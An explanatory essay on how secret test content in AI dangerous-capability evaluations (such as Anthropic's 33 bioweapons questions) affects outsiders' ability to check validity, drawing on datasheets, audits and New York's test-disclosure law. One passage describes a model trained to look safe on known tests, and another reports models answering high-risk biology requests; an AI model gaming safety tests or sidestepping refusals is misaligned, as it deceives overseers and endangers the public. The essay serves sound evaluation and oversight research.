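# Secret test content in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI, and how outsiders can check whether the tests are valid

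## What is withheld in a dangerous-capability test, and what validity means

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network or guiding a person through making a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, often with help from specialist firms and government institutes. They publish the results in a model report (also called a model card or system card) and use them to justify decisions such as releasing the model only with extra safeguards. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the usual AI benchmark, a fixed set of questions with answers, is public, so anyone can rerun it and verify the score. Dangerous-capability evaluations are often kept secret, because good questions and answers about making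 a weapon would help someone make one. People outside the developer then have to judge a safety claim without seeing the test behind it.

Anthropic's May 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4 includes one such test, called "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Staff with biosecurity experience at the consultancy Deloitte wrote its 33 questions, which concern specific steps toward a biological weapon. External experts marked the model's answers by hand, using a separate rubric (written scoring rules) for each question. Anthropic compared them with answers that three groups gave in the summer of 2024: novices with science or engineering degrees, an intermediate group with degrees in the relevant field, and experts with doctorates in it. The threshold was matching or beating the experts on 27 of the 33 questions. Claude Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than each of two earlier Claude models.

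A reader could therefore learn a fair amount about the test, but not what its questions were. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, single out this test as a case where one example question would have helped. Without it, they point out, outsiders cannot tell whether the questions require recalling facts or reasoning and planning, or whether a general summary would score as well as a detailed technical answer. Anthropic also did not report how many graders it used or how closely they agreed, although it warned that the test had "low scoring reliability" because people graded it. A smaller problem is that the threshold includes questions on which the model equals the experts, whereas the published score covers questions it answered better than they did, and the report does not explain how ties were treated.

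The release decision did not depend on these 33 questions. In a separate trial, people planning how to acquire a weapon scored 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% with only basic internet resources. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the danger and applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.1, the company ran only automated tests, and Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) contains no result for the hand-graded questions.

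Since then the tests have moved on to harder abilities. By 2026 Anthropic was treating several Claude models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. The open question for Claude Mythos 5.1 was whether it could replace the rare specialists a team would need for a novel weapon. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that this was unlikely on the public evidence. It objects that the judgement may have rested on fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no third-party check of its chemical and biological claims.

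### The layers of an evaluation

A test is seldom secret as a whole. A developer can publish some parts and withhold others. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cover most of these parts in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that they refined with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

The outermost layer is the threat model, a description of who might cause the harm, how, and where AI would help. Anthropic published an outline of its threat model, which concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree who try to make or obtain a weapon and use it. If a developer keeps its threat model secret, readers may see a score on laboratory troubleshooting but be unable to tell which danger it relates to.

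That contains the test items, which are the individual questions or tasks. Withholding them hides the test's content and difficulty, but they can be withheld only in part. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish at least one item with an answer, redacting the dangerous parts if necessary, and to state whether the item is typical. Their made-up example hides the pathogen and the protocol steps, but readers can still see that the item requires a long laboratory plan rather than a one-line fact.

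The answer key (the correct answers) and the rubric determine what earns a mark. Keys contain mistakes, and a rubric can be too strict, for example by rejecting a correct quantity because it is given in different units. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, such strictness makes the model look safer than it is, and outsiders cannot notice this while the rubric is secret.

The grader, who applies the rubric, may be a person or another model. If the grading process is secret, readers can't tell how qualified the graders were, whether they knew which answers came from a machine, or how often they disagreed. Automated graders may also be biased, since McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that models recognise answers from their own model family and give them higher marks.

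Elicitation means the prompts, tools and tuning that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers did not try hard enough, and a reader needs the details of elicitation to tell which. In the assessment of Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic had published the limits for a task in designing RNA sequences: two to three hours for human participants, and two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for the model. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimated from these figures that the humans had two to ten times the resources, so the score may understate the model's ability. This objection could be raised without seeing any test items because Anthropic had published some of the elicitation details.

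A developer may also withhold the raw answers, which are the model's responses before scoring. On a set of "creative biology" questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but scored 0.81 when only the best of 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic preferred the average, arguing that an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That argument is reasonable, and the company published both figures. When it publishes only one, outsiders need the raw answers to calculate the other or to regrade the test.

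Readers also need a comparison to interpret a model's score. Human experts average 22.1% on SecureBio's virology test, and a reader who didn't know this would think a model that scored 30% had done badly. If the human scores are withheld, readers can only rank models against each other.

The last layer is the decision threshold, the score at which the developer changes its judgement of the risk. For one group of long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a result below 50% as ruling out the ability it feared, one above 80% as confirming it, and anything between as a reason for more testing. If nobody outside has seen a threshold, the developer can change it after seeing the score. Anthropic nevertheless withholds some thresholds and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, which it describes as "sensitive".

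### Validity, reliability, information hazard and contamination

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Measuring what Matters* with a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to handle, so a high score is evidence that a model can do sums with such numbers, but poor evidence that it can do arithmetic with large numbers, where language models struggle. School word problems have a related weakness, because a wrong answer may come from poor reading rather than poor mathematics.

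For the 33 Deloitte questions, a similar worry is whether written answers about steps towards a weapon show how much the model would help a novice at a laboratory bench. Anthropic said it was uncertain about the relative importance of theoretical knowledge and hands-on skill. The same doubt led the research group Epoch AI to write *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* after the release of Claude Opus 4. Publishing a test lets other people find its weaknesses, but does not settle such doubts by itself, because someone still has to look. When Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 published benchmarks, only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

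Reliability, which is separate from validity, is whether a test gives the same result when repeated. If two teachers give the same essay very different grades, their marking scheme is unreliable. Reliability alone does not make a test valid, since a kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy is reliable but wrong. Agreement among graders can be measured with standard statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Anthropic's warning about hand grading concerned reliability, but Reed and colleagues' complaint that readers cannot see what the questions require a test-taker to do is about validity, and better agreement among graders would not resolve it.

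Using a small number of questions also adds uncertainty. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide on the website of Canada's innovation department, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its score on other questions of the same kind could plausibly lie between 74% and 89% (a 95% confidence interval). The same calculation for 17 of 33 gives a wide range, roughly 35% to 67%, but all of it is well below the threshold of 27, or 82%. Chance in the choice of questions therefore does little to threaten Anthropic's reading. To bring the score up to the threshold, ties or one-sided grading errors would have to change the result on ten questions. Whether these were the right questions remains open.

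*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Its simplest example is a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when they will be home. The information need not be secret. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which pointing out the dangerous part of a mass of published material saves an adversary the search. A test item copied from a textbook could create this hazard if its place in the test marks it as an important step.

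Contamination occurs when test items reach a model's training data, so that the model's score no longer shows its ability on new items. Bean and colleagues report that models' scores on a well-known set of school mathematics problems dropped significantly on similar new problems, which probably indicates contamination. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, memorised answers inflate the score and raise a false alarm. The opposite error, in which a dangerous model appears safe, is worse. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, warn that a developer could train a model to look safe on the known test, much as Volkswagen tuned its cars for the emissions test, and the good behaviour would then probably not carry over to other situations.

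### Who is kept out, and for what reason

ISED distinguishes three audiences for the details of an evaluation: the public, trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and the model's developers. An evaluator can decide separately whether to share the details with each. The public cannot see the 33 Deloitte questions, but Anthropic could run them on its own models. Anthropic also shares its complete assessment, including the parts it withholds from everyone else, with the outside partners who test its models before release. SecureBio's virology test circulates among competing major labs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

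Evaluators keep the content of tests of AI models' nuclear capabilities from both the public and the developer. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Claude for nuclear and radiological risks and gives only high-level metrics and guidance to Anthropic, which does not publish the results. An evaluator cannot keep test questions secret from the developer once they are public, but it could publish them after the model has taken the test, as exam boards do.

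Which of these arrangements makes sense depends on the reason for the secrecy. If the material is hazardous, the aim is to keep it from people who might misuse it. Shevlane and colleagues count datasets as hazardous because others could train a model on them, and elicitation techniques because they could help a bad actor get the same performance from a similar model. Even the result alone may be hazardous if it proves that something is possible. Delaying publication by a year does not remove the hazard, because a recipe would work just as well then. The remedies are redaction and access for vetted readers. McCaslin and colleagues add third-party attestation, in which an independent body publicly states that it has seen the withheld details and reports what it concluded.

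Protecting a test from contamination requires a different kind of secrecy, which even a set of school arithmetic problems may need. The test has to be kept from the developer, but a trustworthy professor can hold a copy without doing any harm. The usual remedy is a held-out set, meaning test items that the evaluator shows to no one outside, so that a gap between the scores on public and hidden items reveals contamination. How large the hidden part must be is disputed. ISED argues that it has to be a large proportion of the test, since developers can use released items to generate similar ones for training. Reed and colleagues observe that publishing a single example adds little risk of contamination.

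The remaining reason for secrecy is commercial. Elicitation methods can be worth money, and a firm may not want rivals to copy them. Shevlane and colleagues also see a public interest here: a competitor who learns before release that it is falling behind may rush its own model and spend less time on safety. This concern fades once the model is on sale. For trade secrets, the natural remedy is a reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement, as in a financial audit. Bostrom's definition of "information hazard" is broad enough to include a firm's loss of intellectual property, so the term can blur the difference between security and commercial reasons. If a developer calls a detail "sensitive" without saying whether it would help a terrorist or a competitor, the reader cannot tell which remedy to ask for.

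Proposals for handling secret test content fall into five groups. Some would publish the tests and open them to any auditor, arguing that a claim nobody can check deserves little credit. Others would withhold hazardous material and accept that the public must take part of the result on trust. A third group would publish in part, describing each layer of the test as fully as safety allows and redacting what would help an attacker. A fourth would let trusted reviewers in government institutes or independent organisations read the closed material and state publicly what they found. The fifth and most technical proposal is to run the test under cryptographic protection, so that evaluator and developer can prove which test was run on which model without handing over either one.

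## The case for publishing tests and opening them to any auditor

The case for publication comes mainly from AI ethics researchers, who made it between 2018 and 2022 in work on products such as face recognition and hiring software. They wanted developers to document their data and let outsiders check companies' claims about their systems. They were not writing about weapons, but it is reasonable to extend their argument to dangerous-capability evaluations. A developer that says its model cannot help make a weapon is making a claim about a product, and readers have the usual reasons to doubt it.

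### Why outsiders should read the test

Test authors choose what to include, and others could reasonably choose differently. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, show this with two public tests that many researchers treated as measures of general ability. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs for testing whether software recognises objects. Its creators took their categories from twelve branches of WordNet, an English word database that other researchers had built for a different purpose. In the 2011 version, 45% of the photographs came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. GLUE, a test of language understanding, began with 30 proposals that its creators collected by informally asking colleagues. They narrowed these down largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and awkward formats. Raji,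 Bender and colleagues conclude that "there is no neutral or universal dataset".

Their main complaint is that people read scores on such tests as evidence of general ability, and they recommend testing concrete, well-defined tasks instead. The 33 Deloitte questions on steps towards a biological weapon are much closer to that ideal than ImageNet. Even so, writing them meant deciding which steps to ask about and how hard to make the questions. An expert who thinks most attackers would fail at the laboratory bench would write a different test from one who thinks they would fail at planning, and readers cannot tell which view shaped this one. The pass mark is just as debatable. Raji, Bender and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone who plans to eat a wild mushroom may need 99% or more.

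Advocates of publication also argue that the people who find a flaw are often people the author would not have thought to ask. Because ImageNet was public, two separate pairs of researchers could read its labels, and they found derogatory and offensive categories for people. Its creators had given little thought to the effects of including such words.

The best-known case concerns face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial systems failed to detect her face. She and Timnit Gebru then audited three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, in a study called Gender Shades. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) reports that the programs were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women. The US National Institute of Standards and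 Technology (NIST) had regularly tested face recognition for years. According to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), NIST did not measure differences between demographic groups until after this audit, and so had overlooked that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

This is good evidence for outside audits but weaker evidence for publishing test items. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own photographs and ran them through the products, so they needed access to the systems but not to NIST's photographs. A plain statement that NIST's test did not break down results by group would have exposed the gap in it. An outsider who tried the same approach with a dangerous-capability evaluation would face two difficulties. A released model usually refuses questions about weapons, so unless the developer granted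 special access, the outsider would be measuring the model's safeguards rather than its underlying ability. A good new set of weapons questions would also be as hazardous as the old one.

The remaining argument is that a developer that writes, runs and grades its own test has a stake in the result. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which introduced the model card, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading results, intended or not, and listed third-party audits among the other tools that readers would need.

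Raji, Xu and colleagues give examples of how companies can treat internal critics. Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became critical to its product plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Internal auditors can also drift, less deliberately, towards whatever is easiest to measure. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the company usually has an incentive to get a low score, since a high one can mean costly safeguards or a delayed release. That incentive does not prove that anyone acted on it, and Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 even though the model fell well short of the threshold on the 33 questions.

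Hiring an outside firm only partly solves this. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 people in and around AI auditing and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They distinguish audits by a company's own staff, by contractors, and by people with no contract with the company, and they call only the last "third-party". HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, shows why they make this distinction. It hired a consultancy to audit its product, faced criticism for misrepresenting the results, and made readers sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the report. Raji, Xu and colleagues add that the consultancy had reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and had not independently evaluated its data or models. By the definition in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a specialist firm that writes or runs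 a weapons test under contract to a developer is not a third party.

Outside auditors therefore need access to the system and protection from retaliation, as well as a published test. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist demand to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivered advertisements, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Raji, Xu and colleagues also object to rules that admit only academics, because public interest groups, law firms and journalists ask different questions. They would let all of these groups qualify through training and accreditation, and auditors who misused a company's data would lose their credentials.

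Some of the strongest advocates of outside audits do not ask for everything to be public. Raji, Xu and colleagues write that "disclosure does not need to be direct nor absolute". They point out that NIST protects companies' models by letting companies take its face recognition test through a custom interface. They propose that every audit produce a report to be entered in a register, with summaries available to the public or to vetted people on request. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends compulsory disclosure of "key components of audit findings", which would still allow test questions to be kept secret. These advocates object to letting the company decide who may look, what they may look at and whether anyone hears about it. A developer could meet much of that objection without publishing any questions about weapons, but it would have to stop choosing its own reviewers.

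### Documenting a test without releasing it

Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a document that can describe a dataset without releasing it. They took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet for a dataset answers seven groups of questions in writing. Most of the questions apply equally well to tests and training data, and the makers of a hazardous test could answer a large share of them without revealing any test items.

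| Part of the datasheet | What the questions cover | What the makers of a hazardous test could write |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Purpose, creators, funders | Everything |
| Composition | Number and kind of items, labels, sampling, known errors, outside sources, confidential content | Number, format, broad subjects and known errors, but not the items or the sources behind them |
| Collection process | Who gathered the data, how, when and for what pay; validation; ethical review | Nearly everything, if they leave source documents unnamed |
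| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Changes to the raw data, a link to it, the software | Who wrote the answer key, how they checked it and how many questions they dropped, but no link to the originals |
| Uses | Past uses, other possible uses, uses to avoid | Everything, in general terms |
| Distribution | Who will receive the data, when and how; licences; export controls | Everything, including that nobody outside will receive it |
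| Maintenance | Host, contact, corrections, updates | Everything, if they count corrections rather than quote them |

The last column is an inference from the wording of the datasheet questions, which Gebru and colleagues did not write with weapons in mind. It suggests that four parts could be complete and the other three would have gaps. The gaps matter because they include the content of the test items. Listing the sources would also be a problem, because it would give an attacker an expert-selected reading list. For the 33 Deloitte questions, Anthropic has already published several of the easy answers, such as who wrote the test, its length and its purpose. A datasheet would add how the authors validated the questions, whether they found errors, and what the score should not be used for.

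The datasheet includes questions about confidentiality, though mostly to protect people's privacy. One is whether the data contains anything confidential, such as legally privileged material or medical records. Another, under distribution, is whether export controls or similar rules restrict the dataset or particular items in it. That question suits a weapons test because the makers could explain why a restriction covers some items and not others. No question directly addresses whether reading the data could help someone cause mass harm. The closest ones cover uses to avoid and uses that could harm people through unfair treatment or legal and financial risks. Adding a question about mass harm would be a small change. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) similarly concludes that the datasheet already covers some of what security documentation in general needs,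 and that only a few more questions are necessary.

Documentation and release are separate norms, so a maker can follow one without the other. One of the distribution questions is whether anyone outside the organisation will receive the data, and the maker may answer "no". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no training dataset enter a registry without a datasheet, and an organisation can apply that rule to data it never publishes.

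The model card comes closer to conflicting with secrecy. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a developer may be unable to describe its training data in detail, for example because the data is proprietary, but they say that evaluation data should include datasets anyone can use. One of their example cards describes a program that rates how toxic an online comment is. The training comments were proprietary, but the test was an open set of artificial sentences with different identity terms inserted. The card showed that the first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "lesbian" and "gay", as some users had already noticed. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the test is the part that the developer wants to hide. The recommendation still allows some secrecy, because evaluation data that should "include" public datasets can also include secret ones. A developer could report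 a public test of general laboratory knowledge next to a closed test about weapons, provided it did not present the public test as evidence of what the closed test measures.

The separation has limits. Gebru and colleagues hope that researchers who cannot obtain a dataset will be able to rebuild it from the datasheet. That would be useful for photographs of faces but worrying for questions about pathogens. Coarse descriptions are less worrying than they seem, since anyone who could write expert questions and correct answers from a list of broad subjects would already have most of the knowledge. More specific descriptions are more worrying, but they are also more useful to critics.

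A datasheet also cannot prove that a test is sound. Gebru and colleagues say they do not intend it to prove what a dataset contains or to demonstrate construct validity, although it may hold enough information to show that validity is lacking. If a datasheet disclosed that all 33 questions asked for single facts, for instance, readers would know that the test measured little about planning. If it described a good mixture, they would still have to take the makers' word for it. Answers can be evasive, too. When Gebru and colleagues tried out early versions, product teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in their own section, so the researchers spread them through the document. They also reworded questions to discourage a bare yes or no. A developer could still write "sensitive" in every difficult box, and the datasheet would then tell readers little.

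### New York's law on admission tests

Whole tests have been published on a large scale in education. In 1979, after lobbying by consumer and civil-rights groups, New York passed a "truth in testing" law. According to the New York State Senate's page *Definitions*, the law applies to tests that people pay to take and that universities and professional schools use for selection. These include the SAT and the ACT, the two main college admission tests in the United States. Before the law, people who took the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT) received a score but could not see the questions or the answer key.

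The New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents* sets out the main duties. Within 30 days of releasing results, the testing company must give the state every question that counted towards the score, the accepted answers, and the rules for converting raw marks into reported scores. These documents are public records. For a small fee, test-takers can also obtain the questions, their own answers and the correct ones. The current text requires companies to keep a file of complaints about questions and the companies' replies, and to copy it for anyone who asks. Trial questions, which do not count towards a score, can stay secret.

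The law produced corrections, though not many. *New York Test-Disclosure Law Illegal, Judge Rules* (Walsh, 1990) reports two counts. The testing-reform group FairTest counted hundreds of challenges over about a decade to tests from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the company behind the SAT. About a dozen succeeded, and four of those led to rescoring. The president of ETS counted four errors on the SAT and its preliminary version between 1980 and 1985, two of which required rescoring. The counts cover different tests and periods, so both could be right. *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT*, a page on the personal website Math Lair and so a weaker source, credits the law with exposing two errors in March 1981. It reports that ETS responded to one of them by raising 20,000 of 87,000 scores in New York by an average of ten points, and that 40 to 50 more students received state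 scholarships.

A single mistake in a test can affect many people. In May 1982 the SAT asked how many turns a small circle makes as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The test writers reasoned that the larger circumference is three times as long, so the answer must be three. But going around a circle adds one more turn, so the correct answer is four, which was not among the options. Three New York students found the mistake independently, according to Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982), and the College Board, which sponsors the SAT, recalculated 300,000 scores. The report does not mention the disclosure law, and the students may have remembered the question. Even so, people the test writers had not chosen found a flaw that the writers had missed.

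Statistics can catch some of these errors without publishing the test, but they miss others. If strong students tend to get a question "wrong", for example, the key may be at fault. Wainer (1981), in *Pyramid Power*, examined a wrongly keyed mathematics question on the preliminary SAT and found that even with answers from almost 830,000 students, detailed statistical analysis would not have given any clue to the mistake. One possible explanation is that good students made the same mistake as the question's author. This is only one question, but it shows that somebody sometimes has to read the question and work out the answer. A secret weapons test carries the same risk if the model and the experts who wrote the key share a misconception.

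Walsh reports that about 6% of SAT takers paid ten dollars to see their test booklet, and the College Board said most of them were high scorers from affluent families. If around a million students took the SAT each year, as Education Week reported in 1982, some 60,000 a year saw their booklets, all with a personal reason to look for mistakes. An AI model has no such stake in its score, and no member of the public sees an evaluation's questions by taking it. A published virology test would also attract far fewer competent readers than a mathematics test for teenagers. The New York numbers therefore probably overstate how many errors publication would uncover in a dangerous-capability evaluation, unless someone paid experts to look.

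Most of the documented corrections concerned wrong answers in the key. Publication also led to an argument over the larger question of whether the tests measured what they should, but did not settle it. FairTest used the released questions to argue that the SAT was biased against women and minorities, which the College Board and ETS strongly disputed. Still, FairTest could quote the questions to make its case, while no outsider can quote the 33 Deloitte questions.

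Testing companies complained mainly about cost. A test whose questions are public needs a replacement, and in a lawsuit that Education Week (1990) reported, the companies argued that writing one took "significant investments of time, professional expertise, and money". In *College Entrance Examination Bd. v. Pataki* (1995), before a federal district court, the companies said that between 1979 and 1990 they had cut the number of their tests in New York while adding dates nationwide. ACT still did not offer all seven of its national test dates in New York, or in California, which had a similar law, when it told students there in *Supporting Transparency and Modernizing Compliance in Testing* (2018) that releasing another version each year was too expensive.

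The Association of American Medical Colleges, which sponsors the MCAT, went further and argued that the supply of usable questions was finite. It sued in 1979, won a temporary order in 1980 that excused it from disclosure, and in 1990 persuaded a judge that the law conflicted with federal copyright. The appeals court reversed that ruling in *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Cuomo* (1991) because the parties genuinely disagreed about whether publication made questions useless. Walter Haney, a testing expert who appeared for the state, thought it "entirely conceivable" that they could be reused. He cited a study predicting that, for an English-language test, the advantage of having seen old versions would become negligible as more of them became available.

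The legislature no longer requires full publication. The MCAT's sponsor now has to file one version every four years. The makers of the SAT and the ACT have to disclose four versions in a year with seven or more regular test dates. Outsiders can still examine complete tests, with answers and scoring rules, but only a sample of the versions.

### Publishing questions after use

In New York, questions become public only after students have sat the exam, so students cannot study them beforehand. Similarly, a model cannot have trained on questions that an evaluator releases after testing it. Its score remains valid evidence, and anyone can examine the questions behind it. But the next model's training data may contain the published questions, which would contaminate its score if the evaluator used them again.

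An evaluator that publishes its questions therefore has to keep writing new ones, which is expensive in this field. Replacing the 33 Deloitte questions would mean paying again for specialists to write questions and rubrics, and for human answers for comparison. New questions would also make models harder to compare, because a score of 17 might reflect easier questions rather than a more capable model. Exam boards deal with this by equating, which uses statistics to put different versions of a test on the same scale, often with the help of questions that appear in more than one version. An AI evaluator could do the same by keeping a held-out set and publishing the rest. Haney's suggestion of reusing published questions is less promising, because a language model may well memorise thousands of old questions and answers in training, which a student cannot do.

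Waiting to release a test until after it has been used does not make its content less dangerous. The question about the rolling circles was harmless once the exam was over, but instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous. New York's rules would also require releasing the answer, which is more dangerous than the question. The law worked because everyone agreed that its questions were safe to read, and the objections were about money, copyright and fairness to later candidates.

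Retiring a test does, however, remove one reason for secrecy, which makes the others easier to judge. If Anthropic no longer uses the 33 questions, it doesn't need to hide them to prevent contamination, and it would have to defend the secrecy on the grounds of hazard or commercial interest. It could do so question by question. Anthropic could publish any question that a biosecurity reviewer considered harmless, such as a calculation from an ordinary laboratory course, along with its answer and rubric. Readers could then at least check how that part of the test was written and marked.

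## The case for withholding hazardous test material

The usual argument for keeping test questions about weapons secret even after the test is over relies on Bostrom's idea of an information hazard. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general thought whose details a capable person can work out alone, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A weapons test can carry both, since the answer key contains data and a question may contain an idea. It can also carry an attention hazard, because the choice of questions draws attention to the steps that experts consider important.

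Bostrom's paper catalogues harms without estimating how common or serious they are, so it doesn't settle whether to keep a test secret. He says the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if there were none, because ignorance has dangers too. Clumsy secrecy can also backfire, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

Shevlane and colleagues apply this thinking to dangerous-capability evaluations. They count test datasets, elicitation techniques, results and trained models as hazardous. A result that reveals a new offensive technology could attract investment in weapons programmes. Elicitation techniques need the most care when finding them took creativity, expert knowledge or long experiments. Testers deliberately make the trained models more dangerous to see what they could do. Shevlane and colleagues compare the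 more original work of this kind to "gain-of-function" research in virology, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities in order to study them.

### How much a leaked test would help an attacker

A leaked test does harm only if it adds to what an attacker can already get from the scientific literature and current AI models.

Published test material would help an attacker most through its answers. A correct, detailed answer about a laboratory step is an instruction, and a rubric listing what a good answer must contain is nearly one. Even some critics of secrecy accept this risk. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) complain that private tests hold back research, and they published 4,157 questions as a safer substitute. They nevertheless write that a dataset of truly sensitive information would make attackers more capable. They cite earlier writing on biosecurity for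 this claim but did not measure the effect themselves.

Current models can already supply many such answers, without any leak, to a person who knows what to ask. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave 52 models 398 requests for high-risk or dual-use biological information (dual-use means useful for both good and harm), all of which a model should refuse when they come from the general public. The least restrictive model gave a substantive reply to 95% of them. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the replies were correct. An attacker with a leaked answer key could pick out the right answer from a model's many attempts, but only for the questions in the test.

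Evidence about the value of written help in general is mixed. In Anthropic's trial, people planning on paper how to acquire a weapon did far better with Claude Opus 4 than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work. According to Marshall and colleagues, the trial found no statistically significant benefit overall, but signs of one on some subtasks. So few people in either group completed the full procedure that the trial could have missed a real effect.

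If access to a whole model gave novices no clear advantage, a few dozen written answers would probably help them less. But the models in that trial are more than a year old, and newer ones are more capable. The trial is also weak evidence about trained people who are stuck on one step, and they might benefit most from a single correct answer.

A test question can help an attacker even without its answer, by showing which steps experts think are difficult or decisive. The evidence for this is mainly how test makers behave. Li and colleagues left some areas of dual-use biology out of their public test because they thought even listing them would be unwise. Marshall and colleagues found that a single topic accounted for 42% to 45% of the requests that the four most cautious models answered when they should have refused. For safety, they refer to the topic only by a code, which makes sense because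 naming it alongside the result would show an attacker where even the best safeguards fail.

Experts disagree about how useful such hints are. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed biosecurity specialists and published eleven of their replies without names in *Anonymous answers*. One expert argues that an adversary able to exploit new biotechnology can probably read the relevant papers, while someone without those skills could do little with a new idea. Another worries that merely acknowledging that a kind of harm is possible may sometimes be the most dangerous information. A third says the disagreement may be about how hard malicious people are likely to try, and admits to having no good numbers for that. AI weakens the argument about unskilled people, since someone who doesn't understand a hint can now ask a model to explain it.

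An attacker could also use the test less directly, by fine-tuning a model on it, which means training the model further on specialised examples until it does better at that kind of task. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI systems may increasingly help users restore abilities that developers had deliberately removed, and lists benchmark datasets among the public materials that could help with imitating restricted tools. This is a forecast, but there is some experimental evidence from specialised biological models whose developers filter hazardous material out of the training data. CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a post from a Princeton University research centre, reports that such a model acquired some of the ability that filtering was meant to prevent. The researchers had suitable data for only one virus, influenza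 A, and the experiment did not involve exam questions.

The fine-tuning argument is strongest for large collections with full answers. Thirty-three questions are probably too few to teach a model a subject, but thousands of questions with expert answers might be enough. However, withholding these collections hinders safety research. Li and colleagues published their questions partly so that researchers could test "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training.

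Test results could also help an attacker choose which model to misuse. Marshall and colleagues publish refusal rates for named models, from about 6% to 96%, and SecureBio keeps a public tracker of them. Both want to put pressure on developers. An attacker probably gains little from the rates, because anyone who tries a few models will soon notice which ones refuse. Combining six models raised the share of requests answered from 95% to only 97.5%. The rankings also go out of date quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, a few weeks after the first run, the refusal rates of three had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points.

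Results about specialised tools may be more sensitive than results about general models, because fewer people know what those tools can do. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier index that placed 13 of 57 biological AI tools in its highest category of concern. According to the *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the index does not disclose which tools it assessed. The public can therefore see how common the problem is without learning which tools are the most concerning. A report on a single named model cannot separate the two in this way. But public benchmarks already show which general models are most capable, so an attacker would learn less from a model's score on a weapons test than from the name of an obscure tool.

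None of these studies measured how much a leaked test would add to what the literature and a current model already provide. Research on the wider danger was also weak until recently. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is out of date because models have improved greatly, but better models do not by themselves make a leaked question more useful, and may make it less useful if they can already answer it. The case for secrecy is good for answer keys and detailed rubrics, plausible for questions that reveal a little-known weakness, and poor for most overall scores.

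### What secrecy does to a field's own reasoning

Secrecy may be one reason for the lack of evidence, since researchers cannot test a claim about danger without the details. Some biosecurity researchers make this complaint about their own community. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* is a forum post by a researcher in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. It describes junior researchers who defer to senior ones without hearing their reasons and concentrate on a handful of approved projects.

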